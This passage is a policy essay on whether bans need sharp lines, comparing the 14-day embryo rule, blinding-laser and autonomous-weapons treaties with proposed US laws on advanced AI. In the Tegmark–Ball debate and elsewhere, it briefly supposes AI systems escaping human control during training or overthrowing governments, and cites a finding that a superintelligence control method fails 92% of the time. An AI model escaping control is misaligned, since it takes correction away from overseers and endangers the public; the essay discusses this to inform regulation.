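For a quarter of a century the limit barely restricted scientists. When Parliament acted, they could keep embryos alive for only a few days, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, wrote in 2017 that until the previous year there had been "no scientific prospect" of reaching the limit. Warnock said the committee had never expected reaching it to take more than 30 years, so its members had not deliberately chosen a limit that would restrict nobody.

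In 2016 two teams reported growing human embryos for up to 13 days and stopping there to respect the 14-day limit. One team worked in New York, where the limit was a guideline and not a national law. Their decision to stop is better evidence that clarity mattered than all the years before it, because the scientists could perhaps have gone on and knew exactly when to stop.

Pressure to extend the 14-day limit grew once it began to restrict research. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing embryos past 14 days from its list of prohibited research and recommended case-by-case review, provided local law and public opinion allowed it. Britain's regulator later backed a limit of 28 days, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026)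 recommended a maximum of 30 days, with a separate time limit for each project that goes past 14 days.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics, argued that the 14-day rule had "little if any effect" while it was out of reach, and that scientists asked for an extension once they might exceed it. She is right about the early decades, which are weak evidence of whether clear lines hold. But the limit is still in British law ten years after it began to matter, and those who want to change it are asking Parliament to do so. It went so long without a serious challenge because obeying it meant giving up little. Its clarity, along with the threat of prosecution in Britain, helps explain why it has held since.

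A limit on AI would probably have no such quiet period. The limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is about a tenth of the training compute behind GPT-4, a model from 2023, so it would cost companies money from the first day. A ban that applied only to AI better than people at everything would cost them less at first, but they are already spending heavily to build it.

### What a chosen line needs

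Officials have to be able to measure whatever defines the line before the harm occurs. A laboratory can record when it fertilised an egg, and the regulator can count the days from then. Extinction fails this requirement. A dangerous ability meets it only if a test can detect the ability while people can still switch the system off.

A chosen line should also be hard for any one party to redefine. British scientists can't grow an embryo past 14 days unless Parliament changes the law, whereas the United States could reclassify its own drones because nobody had the authority to overrule it. Rival governments would need either an outside body to interpret their agreement on AI or a text that left little room for interpretation.

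The line has to permit most of what people value. Fertility research continued under the 14-day limit, which made the limit easier to accept. The missile guidelines came under strain as large drones became important to armies and exporters. Legislators can also permit too much. One commenter on Hernandez's essay thought the American ban on assault weapons had singled out guns partly for their military look while leaving more powerful hunting rifles legal.

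A legislator can avoid such errors without knowing exactly where danger begins. Another commenter noted that any object lighter than 1 kg can safely be ruled out as a nuclear weapon, because the smallest critical mass is larger than that. The Warnock committee likewise set its limit well before an embryo could feel anything. With AI, a wide margin might rule out much useful work, and people disagree about how much margin is necessary.

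Finally, the parties need a procedure for moving the line, especially for AI, where algorithms keep improving. One reader suggested starting with a deliberately overbroad definition and narrowing it as knowledge improves. That would be easier than tightening a loose limit after companies had built products above it. But if a line is hard to redefine, mistakes in it are usually hard to correct. The IAEA's 8 kg threshold has lasted more than four decades and, if its critics are right, has always been too high.

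### Whether an arbitrary line stays put

Critics of chosen lines can object that a number everyone knows is arbitrary is easy to move. Somebody who accepts a 14-day limit on embryo research has no principled reason to refuse 15, just as Schelling's negotiator at 49 per cent has no obvious place to stop. The history of the embryo limit gives this objection some support. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule* describes a burst of proposals shortly before the stem-cell society revised its guidelines, including one to extend the limit by "increments of 2 or 3 days".

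Supporters of this view reply that a number becomes less arbitrary with use. Fourteen days was one of several reasonable limits in 1984, but by 2016 it had become a focal point, the one limit that scientists in many countries already followed. Progress Educational Trust's *The 14-day limit should be extended to 28 days* acknowledges that researchers keep to the limit even in places with no relevant law. The Nuffield Council proposed a single extension to 30 days rather than a series of one-day extensions. It chose 30 days because that would let scientists study the early formation of organs and the closure of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord.

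This reply is convincing for embryos but less so for AI. The embryo limit had decades to become familiar before anyone had much reason to resent it, whereas companies and governments would have strong reasons to contest a new AI limit immediately. Familiarity also doesn't always protect a limit. The missile guidelines were 33 years old when the White House decided that some US drones no longer fell under their strictest category.

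## The view that a ban can work without a sharp line

Much of the law on dangerous activities has no bright line. Employers must keep workplaces reasonably safe and doctors must show reasonable skill, and courts apply both duties without a numerical threshold. Some writers on AI policy think a law on AI could work the same way. They would have someone judge each case, though they disagree about who should judge and when.

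### Making developers prove safety

In the debate that Shapira hosted, Tegmark described a scheme that reverses the burden of proof. The law would name harms that society will not accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. If credible experts thought a system could cause such a harm, its developer would have to persuade an independent panel that it would not. Engineers call this kind of argument a safety case. Tegmark calls the panel an "FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration.

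The statute would not mention superintelligence, but it would in effect ban it until someone could show that it was safe. Tegmark and three graduate students calculated that one popular method of controlling superintelligence would fail 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario, and no panel could approve a system with that failure rate.

His main example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that damaged unborn children. He said a law against medicines that cause missing limbs would have been foolish, because the next drug might damage the kidneys instead. He also said that thalidomide had harmed over 100,000 American babies, which is wrong. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but investigators counted fewer than 20 in the United States. The American number was so low because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, withheld approval of the drug.

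The actual history supports Tegmark's argument better than his own account of it does. When Kelsey first held up the thalidomide application in 1960, she did not know that the drug harmed fetuses. She thought the evidence of safety was thin, and later worried about reports of nerve damage in adults. No statute had named the harm to fetuses, but the drug stayed out of American pharmacies because the company had to satisfy her that it was safe.

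Ball replied that regulators rarely ask anyone to prove a negative. An aircraft maker, for example, has to make positive statements about a plane's parts, such as that the turbine blades have a certain chemistry, but does not have to prove that the plane will never crash. Ball could not see what the equivalent statements would be for a system that can attempt almost any intellectual task.

Tegmark answered that governments can ask for an overall figure, and said the law requires builders of nuclear reactors to show a risk of meltdown below one in 10,000 years. American law actually requires "adequate protection" of the public, and the regulator uses that figure as a benchmark when judging whether a design provides it. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk because they know how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable records for superintelligence, so Ball is right that a developer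 would struggle to make the case. Tegmark considers that a reason to refuse permission. He and Ball disagree about who should bear the risk when nobody can estimate it.

The comparison with medicines has a more serious flaw. A drug company can test a new compound on a few volunteers before millions take it. But if an AI system could escape control during training, its developer would have to argue that it was safe before there was a system to test. Ball argued that researchers must build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe, and he feared that whichever group was allowed to do so would hold a monopoly.

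Ball also expected the regulator's remit to grow. He would not worry if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because he thought all nine justices would vote no. But he thought a board that included union representatives and also considered jobs might block a useful model. Tegmark agreed that people had signed the Statement on Superintelligence for many different reasons. He offered to start with one light requirement, a quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the US government. A statute that narrow would restrain the regulator at first, but legislators could widen it later. They could also tighten a numerical limit, so Ball's worry applies to bright lines as well as standards.

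### Crimes defined by intent

In 2024 the blogger tsvibt, in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, questioned whether the difficulty of defining AGI rules out a ban. Courts already rule on states of mind that nobody can observe. To convict someone of murder, they generally have to find that the killer intended serious harm and did not act in self-defence. A legislature could similarly make it a crime to conspire to write an AGI, or to pay someone whose job description is to make one. The police would presumably shut down a company that hired nuclear engineers to blow up a city, even if its staff had only done calculations on a whiteboard.

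tsvibt, who disclaimed any knowledge of policy, thought such a law would slow research even if people could evade it, because researchers want to publish and to do work that their society respects. That seems plausible for companies that openly recruit people to build superintelligence.

The analogy with murder is weaker than it looks, because the jury in a murder trial considers intent in order to classify a death that everyone agrees took place. A training run for an illegal AGI could look like any other training run, so the prosecution would depend almost entirely on intent. Jurors understand what the members of a murder conspiracy planned, but they would have to be told what an AGI is before they could decide whether a company intended to build one. tsvibt saw part of this problem, noting that a company could say it was building a scientific tool that is good at thinking and bad at acting.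 The purpose test in the blinding-laser protocol allows a similar excuse.

Developers can also produce abilities they never aimed for. A law against recklessness, meaning knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, would cover such cases regardless of what the developers wanted to build. American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to follow, but accept some vagueness. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court threw out a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes posing a "serious potential risk of physical injury". The clause required judges to imagine a typical version of each crime, but the majority had no objection to laws that apply a phrase such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

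Hernandez would answer that vagueness is tolerable only where society can survive the mistakes, as it can with tax law. This objection is strong against any law that works only by punishing people afterwards, but weaker against a vague law that officials enforce in advance.

### Leaving the decision to officials

The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules and standards differ in when somebody works out what the law requires. With a rule, legislators or regulators do this before anyone acts, whereas with a standard, a court does it afterwards. A rule therefore usually takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work each time a company has to predict what it means or a court has to apply it.

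The choice between a rule and a standard depends partly on how often cases arise. If a rule costs $10 million more to write than a standard but saves $100,000 in every case, it pays for itself after 100 cases. Traffic police would reach that number almost at once, which helps explain why speed limits are rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of leading AI laboratories at roughly five. If they gave rise to 20 cases a year between them, the rule would take five years to pay for itself, and changes in the technology would probably have made it outdated by then.

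If cost were the only concern, then, a standard would suit the most advanced AI. But Kaplow also considered how well people obey the law. Someone who can look up a rule cheaply is more likely to follow it, while someone who has to guess what a standard requires may take too much care or too little. A large AI company can pay for good legal advice, but it may still interpret the law in its own favor because it has so much to gain.

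Officials can reduce companies' guesswork and keep their own discretion. The commenter who described Japan's tax authority to Hernandez said that it publishes answers to questions from companies' lawyers, and that companies can generally rely on those answers unless they exploit a gap in bad faith. Hernandez doubted that this would work in Europe without strict liability, which applies regardless of fault, and feared that companies would move their most dangerous projects abroad. One commenter's account is weak evidence about Japan, but Britain has had something similar since 2013. Its tax office can cancel the benefit of a scheme that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action.

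A rule that relies on discretion works only as well as the officials who apply it. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement to pass government tests would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. A small agency can check a number, but it needs experts and time to judge whether a safety case is sound.

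### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball proposed a way around the problem of defining dangerous AI before he debated Tegmark. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that the law should impose duties on the companies that develop the most advanced AI, whatever models they build. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research into broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

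Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, whereas Tegmark compares them with drug makers. A pill seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run. An AI company can create danger by guarding a secret badly or failing to notice a saboteur on its staff. Under their approach, a company might have to report regularly on its systems' new abilities and dangerous tendencies, and before any decision likely to make those systems much more capable. Nobody would need to settle what counts as a new model. They leave open how strict the duties should be, from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants face.

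Auditors can measure spending far more easily than intelligence. The sample wording still refers to reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", but the phrase matters less because so few companies spend $1 billion on anything close to such reasoning. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could treat them as one business, as banking regulators do with firms under common control.

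They take more seriously another objection, that dangerous abilities might spread to developers well below the spending limit, and they admit that they have no "very good answer" for that case. A law that covered only the biggest spenders would let a developer with a $900 million budget build anything. Their approach can therefore determine which developers must answer to a regulator, but it cannot by itself define what nobody may build.

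Lawmakers already use company size in this way. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, laws in California and New York use revenue to identify "large frontier developers", and one federal draft would count a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million.

### American proposals in December 2026

Most of the American proposals in late 2026 combined several of these ideas. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes one that took the opposite course, a permanent ban. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI before it in early December, none of which was a ban or had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

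Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are deployed, even internally. It would also let CAISI make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use that power to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, but an emergency power to halt dangerous models would apply almost immediately. The third bill, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, sets no binding federal safety standards.

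In November, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out a plan, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents as principles for legislation. Under it, the government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

| Proposal | Fixed in advance (rule) | Left to judgement (standard) |
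|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | No release of an advanced model without approval | Whether a model is safe enough to approve |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Tests before any deployment, including internal use | Whether a model is too dangerous; how fast abilities may grow |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Whether a model is dangerous enough to block |
| Amodei's plan | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days | Which training is too risky; which models are "much stronger" |

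The procedures are mostly rules, but the final decisions are governed by standards. Some of those standards would later become rules. If CAISI capped how much the scores of a company's models could rise in six months, the company would have a numerical limit. Officials can also change a limit they set themselves faster than Congress can amend a statute, which is useful when the technology changes this fast.

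A numerical threshold does not always give a ban a sharp line, though. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) described a draft bill from Anthropic that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Somebody would have to forecast that harm to apply the thresholds, so they are less precise than they look. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft could make it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous release.

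### One training run under three laws

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP. It has a new training method and expects the model to take over most of its AI research.

The run is legal under a flat cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. An inspector with access to the computing records can confirm this without asking what the model is for. The cap would also stop a second company from using 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that only forecasts the weather.

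Suppose the law instead forbids training any system that poses an unreasonable risk of escaping human control. The weather company can go ahead. The first company asks its lawyers, who write that the risk is small, and its executives have a strong incentive to believe them. A regulator that hears of the plan in time can ask a court to stop it. Otherwise the court will consider the question only after something has gone wrong.

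In an approval system, the first company has to submit a safety case and wait. Its evidence comes from older models, and the experts cannot agree on whether the new method will produce a model that behaves like those. If the company bears the burden of proof, the experts refuse the permit. The weather company gets its permit after a delay of a few weeks.

The approval system also creates its own bright line, because anyone can check whether a company has a permit, even if officials argued for months over whether to grant it. A police officer can likewise check a driving licence without retesting the driver. Legislators must still decide who has to apply, perhaps by setting a limit on a company's spending or the size of a training run. A badly placed limit does less harm here than in a ban, since a harmless project that exceeds it faces only a review, but a dangerous project below it would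 still avoid review.

### Standards between states that share no court

Each of these systems needs someone to make the final decision, and rival governments have no shared authority to do that unless they create one. Even friendly regulators can judge the same evidence differently. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. The American regulator cleared it to fly again in November 2020, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. With AI, each government would also have a reason to be lenient with its own companies and suspicious of other countries' companies.

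States have banned whole classes of weapons with standards that require judgement. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 applies a similar test to toxic chemicals, but it adds lists of named substances, quantities above which states must declare them, and an international body of inspectors. The biological treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining it. The treaties differ in other ways too, so comparing them does not prove that inspection makes a standard work. Both treaties show that states will sign a ban that depends on judgement, and the chemical treaty shows that a vague ban can be combined with precise rules about what inspectors look at.

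Tegmark thinks governments may not need a common judge. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party would never let a company build something that might overthrow it, and that American security officials are starting to see the same threat. If he is right, each country could run its own approval system out of self-interest. But governments would have to estimate the danger similarly, and even Tegmark and Ball, two Americans with much the same evidence, disagree widely about it. A government that thought the risk as small as Ball does would approve training runs that its rivals considered a threat to everyone.

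*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation and then try to extend it to other countries. Governments could then study each other's decisions before they had to rely on them. A later treaty could make a rule out of the part of this regulation that outsiders can check. For example, it could forbid any training run above an agreed size until a national regulator has approved it and sent the safety case to the other parties. A rival that detected an unreported run could prove a breach, but it would find it much harder to prove that a regulator had approved a run too leniently.

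## How sharp the line around blinding lasers is

Scharre and Lamberth cite the bans on blinding lasers and poison gas as examples of clear and simple prohibitions. Although "no blinding lasers" is easy to say, the rule was harder to write down because armies use lasers for many jobs, almost any military laser can damage an eye, and governments wanted to keep nearly all of these lasers.

### What the four articles forbid

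The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (CCW Review Conference, 1995) supplements the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The protocol's rules take up four short articles.

Under Article 1, states may not use laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether blinding is a weapon's only combat function or one of several. They may not transfer such weapons to anyone, but they may still develop, build and store them. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), published just before the conference, had called for a ban on production as well.

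The phrase about combat functions stops a maker from excusing a blinding weapon by giving it a second use. But the article protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses, so it doesn't protect a soldier looking through binoculars or a gunner's sight.

Article 2 covers all military lasers, including the lawful ones. Armies must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid blinding people permanently, such as training their troops. This is a standard, because somebody has to judge what was feasible. Article 3 exempts blinding that is a side effect of the "legitimate military employment" of lasers, including lasers aimed at optical equipment.

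The only number is in Article 4, which defines permanent blindness as a seriously disabling, irreversible and uncorrectable loss of sight, with acuity below 20/200. A person with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet from a chart to read what someone with normal sight reads from 200. Because the test uses both eyes together, a soldier who loses one eye and sees well with the other is not permanently blind under the definition. An optician can measure acuity, so the number draws a bright line between injuries, but to decide whether a weapon is illegal, a lawyer still has to work out whether its designers meant it to cause an injury that severe.

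### Why one laser can both dazzle and injure

The lasers that remain lawful have four main uses. Range-finders measure distance by timing a pulse of light to a target and back. Target designators mark a target so that a guided bomb can home in on the reflected light. Anti-sensor lasers overload or burn out cameras and sights. Dazzlers produce a glare that briefly stops people from seeing properly.

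A laser beam widens as it travels. Far enough from the laser, its width grows in proportion to distance, so its area grows with the square of the distance and its intensity falls by the same factor. Someone at 300 m is six times as far away as someone at 50 m, so the person at 50 m receives light 6 × 6 = 36 times as intense.

A one-watt green laser whose beam widens by a millimetre for every metre it travels has a beam 30 cm across at 300 m, with an average intensity of about 1.4 milliwatts per square centimetre (mW/cm²). A common safety limit for a quarter-second exposure to visible light, roughly the time it takes to blink, is about 2.5 mW/cm², so at 300 m the laser can dazzle people without exceeding the limit. At 50 m the beam is only 5 cm across and its intensity is about 51 mW/cm², or 20 times the limit. Even though the limit includes a safety margin, that is high enough to cause a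 permanent burn.

Nobody can predict exactly how a laser will affect a person's eyes. The United States' *Memorandum of Law* (1988), in which army lawyers defended the legality of lasers as weapons against people, explains that the eye focuses visible and near-infrared laser light onto a tiny spot on the retina, concentrating it about 100,000 times. A strong exposure causes a large burn and bleeding inside the eye. Weaker exposures cause smaller burns without bleeding, and the weakest cause only glare. Fog, dust, the width of the pupil and the direction in which the person is looking all affect the outcome.

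Binoculars change it even more. A pair with 50 mm lenses gathers about 50 times as much light as a pupil opened to 7 mm in the dark. A soldier using them at 300 m receives about as much light as one without them at 42 m, but Article 1 protects only the second soldier.

No limit on power would separate blinding lasers from other lasers. Human Rights Watch accepted in 1995 that some range-finders might not differ much technically from laser weapons. It argued that "function, mission, and intent" still set them apart, because a range-finder helps another weapon hit its target while a laser weapon does the damage itself.

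| Laser | Can it injure eyes? | Position under the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Range-finder or target designator | Yes, especially at short range | Lawful, with precautions |
| Dazzler | Yes, if the target is too close | Lawful if its designers meant the effect to be temporary |
| Laser against unmanned cameras | Yes, if somebody is in the beam | Lawful |
| Laser against sights with a soldier behind them | Yes, and the sight makes it worse | Lawful on the wording, though campaigners objected |
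| Laser designed to blind the naked eye | Yes | Illegal to use or transfer, legal to own |

Hardware can still provide evidence of purpose. A dazzler needs visible light, and some models lower their power automatically when a person comes too close. People cannot see near-infrared light, so a near-infrared laser cannot dazzle them, though it can burn their retinas. An army that issued one for use against people would struggle to explain why. But range-finders also use near-infrared light, so an inspector would have to know what the device was meant for.

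### How a ban on an act became a ban on a design

*Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) traces the idea of a ban to a Swedish proposal of 1973. In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to condemn the blinding effect of laser weapons, but few governments supported them. Sweden returned in 1988 with a narrower proposal to ban the use of lasers as weapons against people. It allowed range-finding, temporary flash effects and incidental blinding. That proposal also failed, but the 1995 protocol left the same three things legal.

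In their memorandum a few months later, the American lawyers attacked this distinction. They imagined soldiers riding on the outside of a tank. An army could lawfully blind them with a laser that was guiding a missile to the tank, but under the Swedish proposal it could not use a laser to blind a soldier walking ten metres away. The lawyers considered this a contradiction. The injury would be the same, but the laws of war often distinguish between harm that an attacker intends and harm that is a side effect of pursuing a lawful aim. For example, an army may not target civilians, but it may attack a military target knowing that some civilians could die, as long as the expected harm is not excessive.

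Between 1989 and 1991 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held four meetings of military, legal and medical experts. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* recounts their discussions, which were partly about self-interest. The experts expected blinding lasers to spread quickly because they would be light and cheap, and expected rich countries to have them to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch thinks this helped convince armed forces that they would be safer if nobody had the weapons.

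In January 1995 the American delegate, Michael Matheson, still argued at a preparatory meeting that the problems a ban would cause for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits". The draft from that meeting would have forbidden armies to use laser beams as a method of warfare against people's eyesight in a way that causes permanent blindness. The ICRC wanted a shorter rule: "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited."

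That year the Chinese company Norinco exhibited a laser at an arms fair in the Philippines and advertised injuring eyesight as one of its main applications. A fact sheet cited by Human Rights Watch calls it the ZM-87 Portable Laser Disturber. On 31 August the United States approved a contract for prototypes of the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser that the army said could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. The next day the defence secretary, William Perry, reversed American policy and prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision".

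Those words went into Article 1 almost unchanged. In Vienna, delegates debated whether "specifically" meant "exclusively", and the Americans accepted the ICRC's view that a weapon with two functions should be illegal if one of them was to blind. But the Americans feared that an ambiguous text would expose soldiers to war crimes charges after an accident, so they secured the exemption in Article 3 with British support. Campaigners replied that exempting lasers aimed at optical equipment amounted to not regulating blinding lasers at all. According to Arkin, the committee that negotiated the text adopted it on 6 October 1995. The full conference followed on 13 October, which is the date given in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996). The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998, and 109 countries had joined by 2018, according to *China -outlaws of the sea* (Montalvan,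 2023).

The January draft and the ICRC's sentence would both have banned the act of blinding people, whatever the device. Article 1 instead bans the use of a type of weapon. If a soldier deliberately blinded someone with an ordinary range-finder, Article 1 would not apply, because nobody designed the range-finder to blind. The soldier would presumably be breaking the duty of precaution in Article 2, but that duty is vaguer.

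The change did make the ban easier for soldiers to follow. Before an army issues a laser, its lawyers review the weapon and decide what it is for. A soldier who receives it can assume it is legal and only needs to know how to use it safely. The line is fairly bright for the soldier because the lawyers have already made the difficult judgement.

### Judging what a weapon is for

The dispute over the American rifle-mounted laser shows how much can depend on that judgement, since both sides agreed on what the laser did but not on what it was for. The army said it had designed the weapon to find and destroy enemy optics. According to a 1994 legal review, a ban on weapons designed solely to blind would not affect it, because harm to people was only an "ancillary" effect. Human Rights Watch answered that the laser would not destroy binoculars, which would instead concentrate the beam into the eye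 of whoever was holding them.

The protocol does not meet this report's definition of a bright line in this case, because an informed outsider and a party to the negotiations disagreed about whether it banned the same weapon. The final text probably favoured the army, because it protects only unenhanced vision and exempts lasers used against optical equipment. Yet the Pentagon cancelled the weapon on 12 October, the day before the conference adopted the protocol. Its spokesman said Perry wanted the United States to take a leading role. The wording alone did not force this decision, so the ban's early success came partly from a broader commitment than the written one.

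Campaigners could argue about the American laser only because they knew so much about it. Human Rights Watch had obtained the 1994 review under the Freedom of Information Act. It had no similar access to Chinese or Russian files, and the protocol doesn't provide for inspectors. Norinco's laser would have been an easy case because of how the company advertised it, but companies can change their advertising.

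A purpose test for AI would have the same weakness. No company says it is designing a system to escape human control, so a ban on AI "specifically designed" to do that would apply to almost no company.

### Dazzlers and disputed injuries

The protocol did not ban dazzlers, and armed forces have continued to use them. American soldiers pointed green ones at drivers approaching checkpoints in Iraq, partly as a warning before opening fire. Before the ban, the commander of a UN withdrawal from Somalia in January 1995 received several experimental lasers but forbade his troops to dazzle anyone with them. Marines instead used one to shine a spot of light on the chest of a man in a crowd, and Arkin reports that this frightened people away.

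Several claims of permanent injury predate the ban. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) repeats the ICRC's account of an American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War who saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker and immediately lost his sight. American military intelligence also considered it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes during the Iran–Iraq war. Neither report establishes that anybody used a weapon made to blind, since a range-finder or a designator could have done the same damage. The soldier was also looking through his own range-finder, so his vision was enhanced and Article 1 would not have protected him.

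A better-documented case from April 1997 is also inconclusive. An American naval officer reported eye damage after photographing a Russian merchant ship from a helicopter near the coast of Washington state. The Pentagon said the injury was consistent with laser exposure, but a search of the ship found no laser.

More recent incidents have mostly involved temporary effects. In February 2023 the Philippine coast guard said a Chinese coast guard ship had briefly blinded some of its crew with a green laser. China's foreign ministry replied that its sailors had used a hand-held speed detector and a light pointer to measure distance and signal directions. *Can the UK counter Russian laser threats?* (Pashby, 2025) reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence said in November 2025 that lasers from the Russian ship *Yantar* had hit Royal Air Force pilots. Militarnyi's *Russian Reconnaissance Ship Blinded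 British Aircraft With a Laser* mentions an earlier incident involving the same ship that July. Despite the word "blinded" in that headline, there is no public evidence that any pilot suffered lasting harm.

None of these incidents is a proven breach. Dazzling someone for a few seconds is not permanent blindness, and the convention governs armed conflict, but Britain and Russia were not at war with each other. Still, the Chinese reply shows how a purpose test works in a real dispute. When the Philippine crew described the light they saw, China could answer by saying what the device was for, and outsiders had no quick way to check.

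The use of lasers against drones will make such questions more common. Laser Wars' *This Is What Laser Warfare Looks Like* discusses a Russian dazzler for use against drones at the port of Novorossiysk. Its intended target is a camera, and no person need be nearby. More powerful lasers burn through the drone itself, and their reflections could blind bystanders. The Lieber Institute's *The Drone Threat, the Laser Response, and the Law* points out that states party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a separate treaty, must review whether any new weapon they acquire is legal. That review would probably treat the blinding of bystanders as incidental under Article 3 of the laser protocol, provided the army had taken precautions.

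No battlefield use of blinding lasers has been confirmed, which is evidence that the ban has held. It is weaker evidence that the line is sharp, because hardly any government has tried to exploit the ban's vague parts. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI considered the military value of blinding lasers limited, which would help explain why so few have tried.

### The same approach applied to autonomous weapons

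In 2015, Human Rights Watch proposed the laser protocol as a model for banning fully autonomous weapons, including its purpose test. To protect ordinary robotics, the proposal would have prohibited research only if the results could serve no other use or if the researchers explicitly intended them for such weapons. Human Rights Watch also argued that the clear wording of the laser ban had reduced the need to judge weapons case by case. It did so for lasers sold to injure eyes, but the American rifle-mounted laser still needed individual judgment.

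CCW states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013, and on 4 September 2026 their group of government experts agreed on a definition. The lawyer Aurel Sari reports in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the definition covers a combination of weapons and other technology that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that kills, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

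At this point, the talks abandoned the laser protocol's approach of defining a weapon by the purpose it was designed for. In a session transcribed by the United Nations, the chair said the definition "does not turn on the purpose for which a system was designed" and that what matters "is what a system is capable of doing". The group had considered wording based on purpose but had not adopted it.

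A capability test has an advantage over a purpose test for this kind of weapon. Suppose a drone's makers design it to require an operator's approval before every attack, but a software setting lets it attack without approval. Under a purpose test, they could say they had built a remote-controlled drone, but the new definition counts it as autonomous because it can kill without anyone's approval.

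The same approach would not have worked for lasers. The Pentagon told Congress in 1995 that "virtually all laser systems" could impair vision in some conditions, so a ban on lasers *capable* of blinding would have included range-finders. The definition of autonomous weapons may also be too broad. Many warships carry automatic guns, which navies have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. Some of these guns could also destroy a crewed aircraft without an operator's intervention, so they would probably count as lethal autonomous weapons.

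Sari sees another problem in the agreed text, which requires only that the parts of a system be "operating together". Earlier drafts required them to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that merely helped, such as a weather station sending useful data to a missile battery that could fire without it. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and the nearest weapon may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Sari concludes that it is not always possible to say in advance which combination is the weapon, and that equipment might fall under the definition merely because it could contribute to an attack. The chair thought the two phrases meant the same thing.

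The definition is also narrow in places. SIPRI noted that an earlier draft would not cover AI that only advises on targets, such as the systems Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. An officer who approves the computer's suggestions after a glance still counts as human intervention. According to the chair, a weapon may also fall outside the definition if soldiers themselves pick out the particular enemy formation it is sent against, but it falls inside if they give it a class of targets, such as tanks in a certain valley, and it chooses among them.

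A broad definition causes fewer problems here than it would in the laser protocol, because a weapon that meets it is not automatically illegal. Later paragraphs of the experts' report contain the prohibitions and restrictions. ICRC (2026) called the July draft of the definition "workable and principled" and the foundation for those paragraphs. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the final report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

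### The November 2026 Review Conference

The definition did not lead to a ban. The CCW's Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without authorising treaty negotiations, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

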